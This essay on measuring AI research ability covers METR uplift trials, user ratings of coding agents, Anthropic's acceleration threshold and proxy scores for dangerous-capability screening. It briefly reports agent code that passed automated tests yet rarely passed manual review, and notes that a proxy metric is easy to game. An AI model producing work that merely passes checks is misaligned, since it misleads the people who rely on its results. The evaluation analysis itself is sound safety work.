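Automatic grading can make agents look more useful than they are. In a 2025 progress report, METR found that an agent's code for a small set of real software tasks often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. Agents are much better now, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

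METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. RE-Bench includes a similar task, but Opus 4.6 already passed 97% of its runs there, which left almost no room for the pass rate to show such a difference. The experiment was a pilot with one well-defined task, and the speed-up could be quite different on open-ended research.

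Developers' opinions of agents don't always follow benchmark scores either. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied more than 36,000 sessions in which about 15,000 people used OpenHands for their own software work. Users could rate the agent from one to five stars after each piece of work. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings from features such as the user's mood and whether the agent pushed its code at the end. They then used the real ratings to correct the model's errors.

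GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven groups of tasks. The correlation between benchmark differences and rating differences was −0.11 for these two models and 0.66 for another pair. If each correlation is based on seven comparisons, the 95% intervals are about −0.80 to 0.70 and −0.18 to 0.94, so the two correlations may not really differ. Still, GPT-5's clear benchmark lead did not make it the clear favorite among users, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks. User ratings are also an imperfect measure of research ability, because a pleasant agent can get five stars for mediocre work.

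### Choosing problems, reading results and learning from them

OpenAI's September report uses a taxonomy from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. MLE-bench, PaperBench and CORE-Bench mostly test building and running. OpenAI's researchers use agents for a similar mix of work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, and OpenAI said that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

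Static benchmarks don't test the choice of problem, because the question writer has already made it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised agents' research judgment. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed within months. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their edge in ideas. If agents are starting to contribute ideas, a forecast based on science questions could miss the change.

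Interpreting an experiment is also different from answering a question about one. A GPQA question supplies the relevant facts, and an expert has checked that they lead to one answer. In real research, a surprising number may be a discovery or a bug, and nobody knows in advance which it is. On SAEScientist-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 5 designed a sensible three-language test but misread the result.

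Learning from experience is even harder to test with separate questions, because a model normally starts each one afresh. A long game might be more informative, because evaluators could compare a model's early and late play to see whether it learns from its mistakes. The website that hosts Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also lists EBR-bench, a benchmark based on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*. Two models with the same GPQA score might differ greatly in how well they learn during such a game. Evaluators would need research scores for both models to find out whether the better learner is also the better researcher.

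### How Anthropic used a general index to measure acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is progress, observed or expected, at twice the rate from before AI contributed much. To measure the rate, Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which draws on the company's internal benchmarks. Here the index serves as a measure of what research has produced, rather than as a predictor of how well a model does research. In METR's assessment, the calculation amounts to

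acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year from March 2024 to October 2025).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

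Index points may not all represent the same amount of progress, which matters more here than in most forecasts because the threshold is a ratio of two slopes. If a point near the top of the scale represented 6% more progress than a point lower down, an acceleration of 1.9 would become 2.0. The benchmarks also consist mostly of well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work.

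Besides using the index, METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed employee surveys and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Outsiders can check little of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table describing which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

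Anthropic's earlier reports had shown how hard it is to apply the threshold. After reviewing the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of staff about their use of AI provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The August report stated that AI had made research faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just under two and describing a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed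 the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold allows for expectations, and there is a good statistical reason to use them. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true acceleration exceeds two is roughly 40%, and the index is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the company waited until the whole interval lay above two, and the relative uncertainty stayed the same, it would not act until its estimate reached about 2.5, which would be late for an early warning.

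Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes a more direct measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by the time people would need to do them, and it depends partly on Claude's own ratings. Forecasters extending a steady trend in general scores would have had little reason to expect so sharp a rise.

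Other proposals would use measures that take even less work to obtain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects that it misses much of what makes a finished model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning if limits were based on it. The weak link between base models' MMLU scores and the finished agents' results supports the first objection.

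### Screening a group of models

A developer choosing among dozens of half-trained models can tolerate many small errors, but discarding the best candidate before the full evaluation is a serious mistake. A score used for this choice must rank similar models correctly, so the evidence for it should come from models as close in ability as the candidates are, run in the scaffold the developer plans to use. The score should also predict research performance better than release date and price, which are easy to look up.

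The proxy's typical prediction error determines how many candidates to keep. Suppose a proxy for a research evaluation had the average error that PACE had on its agentic targets, 3.8 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times as large, or 4.8 points. If they are also independent, the error in the difference between two models' forecasts has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or 6.7 points. A candidate whose forecast is 11 points below the leader's then has about a 5% chance of actually being better, so the developer should run the full evaluation on every candidate within 11 points of the leader. If that includes all of them, the proxy has ruled none out, and the developer must either run the full comparison or choose on other grounds.

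### Tracking a trend

Errors on individual models matter less for a trend because they partly cancel out, but a bias that grows over time can look exactly like progress. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures since the first reasoning models in 2024, but it warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Programming and mathematics are easy to check, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning, so a rising index could overstate progress in open-ended research.

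The cheap score must have kept the same relationship with research scores through several generations of models, and it must be precise enough to measure the change in question. A 90% interval 5 points wide implies a standard error of about 1.5 ECI points for one model, and about 2.1 for the difference between two. Comparing the best models at the start and end of a year therefore can't reliably distinguish growth of 14 points from growth of 17, but a comparison over two years is much more likely to.

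The full evaluation should be run on a few models from every generation, and again whenever developers change how they train. The correction that Chen and colleagues applied to user ratings shows how to combine these results with many cheap ones. In its simplest form,

estimated average = average full score of the tested models + (average proxy score of the others − average proxy score of the tested models).

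Suppose a developer has 200 versions of a model and fully tests 20 of them, chosen at random. Their real average is 26%, but the proxy gives them 32%, which is 6 points too high. The proxy gives the other 180 versions an average of 30%, so subtracting the same 6 points puts their estimated real average at 24%. Repeating this each quarter would keep changes in the proxy's error from distorting the trend. The method fails if the developer tests only its favourite versions, because the proxy's error on those may not be typical.

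### Ruling out a dangerous ability

A safety team's worst error is to clear a model that has the ability they are screening for. A high rank correlation does little to prevent this. The team needs to know how far the proxy has underestimated models newer than those used to build it, and the largest underestimates matter more than the average. The team should also forecast performance with the best scaffold and largest budget that anyone is likely to use.

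Low general scores are especially weak evidence about specialised models. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. If a developer trained a model mainly on machine learning experiments, mediocre scores in chemistry and general knowledge would not rule out strong machine learning research ability.

A cheap score can therefore rule out an ability only when the forecast remains far below the threshold after a generous allowance for error and elicitation. Otherwise, the team should run the full evaluation. If the model then solves nearly every task, the team needs harder tasks or evidence from real work, such as a randomised comparison like METR's. Both Gemini models that passed 1.0 on RE-Bench were below Google DeepMind's alert threshold, so a high research score doesn't by itself show that a model has reached the threshold.

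### An example near the threshold

A safety team must add safeguards if a new model would score 50% or more on a research evaluation. The proxy predicts a score of 44%. The table shows the chance that the real score is at least 50%, first with an average error of 3.8 points and then with twice that error, as might happen with a model trained in a new way. The figures hold if the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low.

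| Predicted score (%) | Chance of 50% or more, average error 3.8 points | Chance of 50% or more, average error 7.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| 35 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 40 | 2% | 15% |
| 44 | 10% | 26% |
| 48 | 34% | 42% |

The prediction is 6 points below the threshold, but there is a 10% chance that the model has reached it. PaperBench costs about $9,300 to run and grade with o1. If the evaluation gives the right answer, it is worth running whenever failing to notice that the model has reached the threshold would do more than about $90,000 of harm. Few teams worried about a dangerous ability would estimate the harm to be that low.

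If the team accepts a 1% risk and uses the smaller error, it could skip the evaluation only if the prediction were 39% or less. It would also have to allow for better elicitation. On PaperBench, a second scaffold raised o1's score by 11 points, and a similar gain here would raise the predicted 44% to 55%. Allowing for that gain as well lowers the cut-off to about 28%, so the predicted 44% is far too high for the team to skip the evaluation.

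The team therefore runs the full evaluation in the stronger scaffold, and the model scores 47% with a standard error of 2 points. The chance that its true average is at least 50% is about 7%, which is still too high. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error. If the score stayed at 47%, the chance would then fall to about 0.1%. Adding questions to the proxy would help far less, since quadrupling the number of questions in PACE cut its average error by only half a point.
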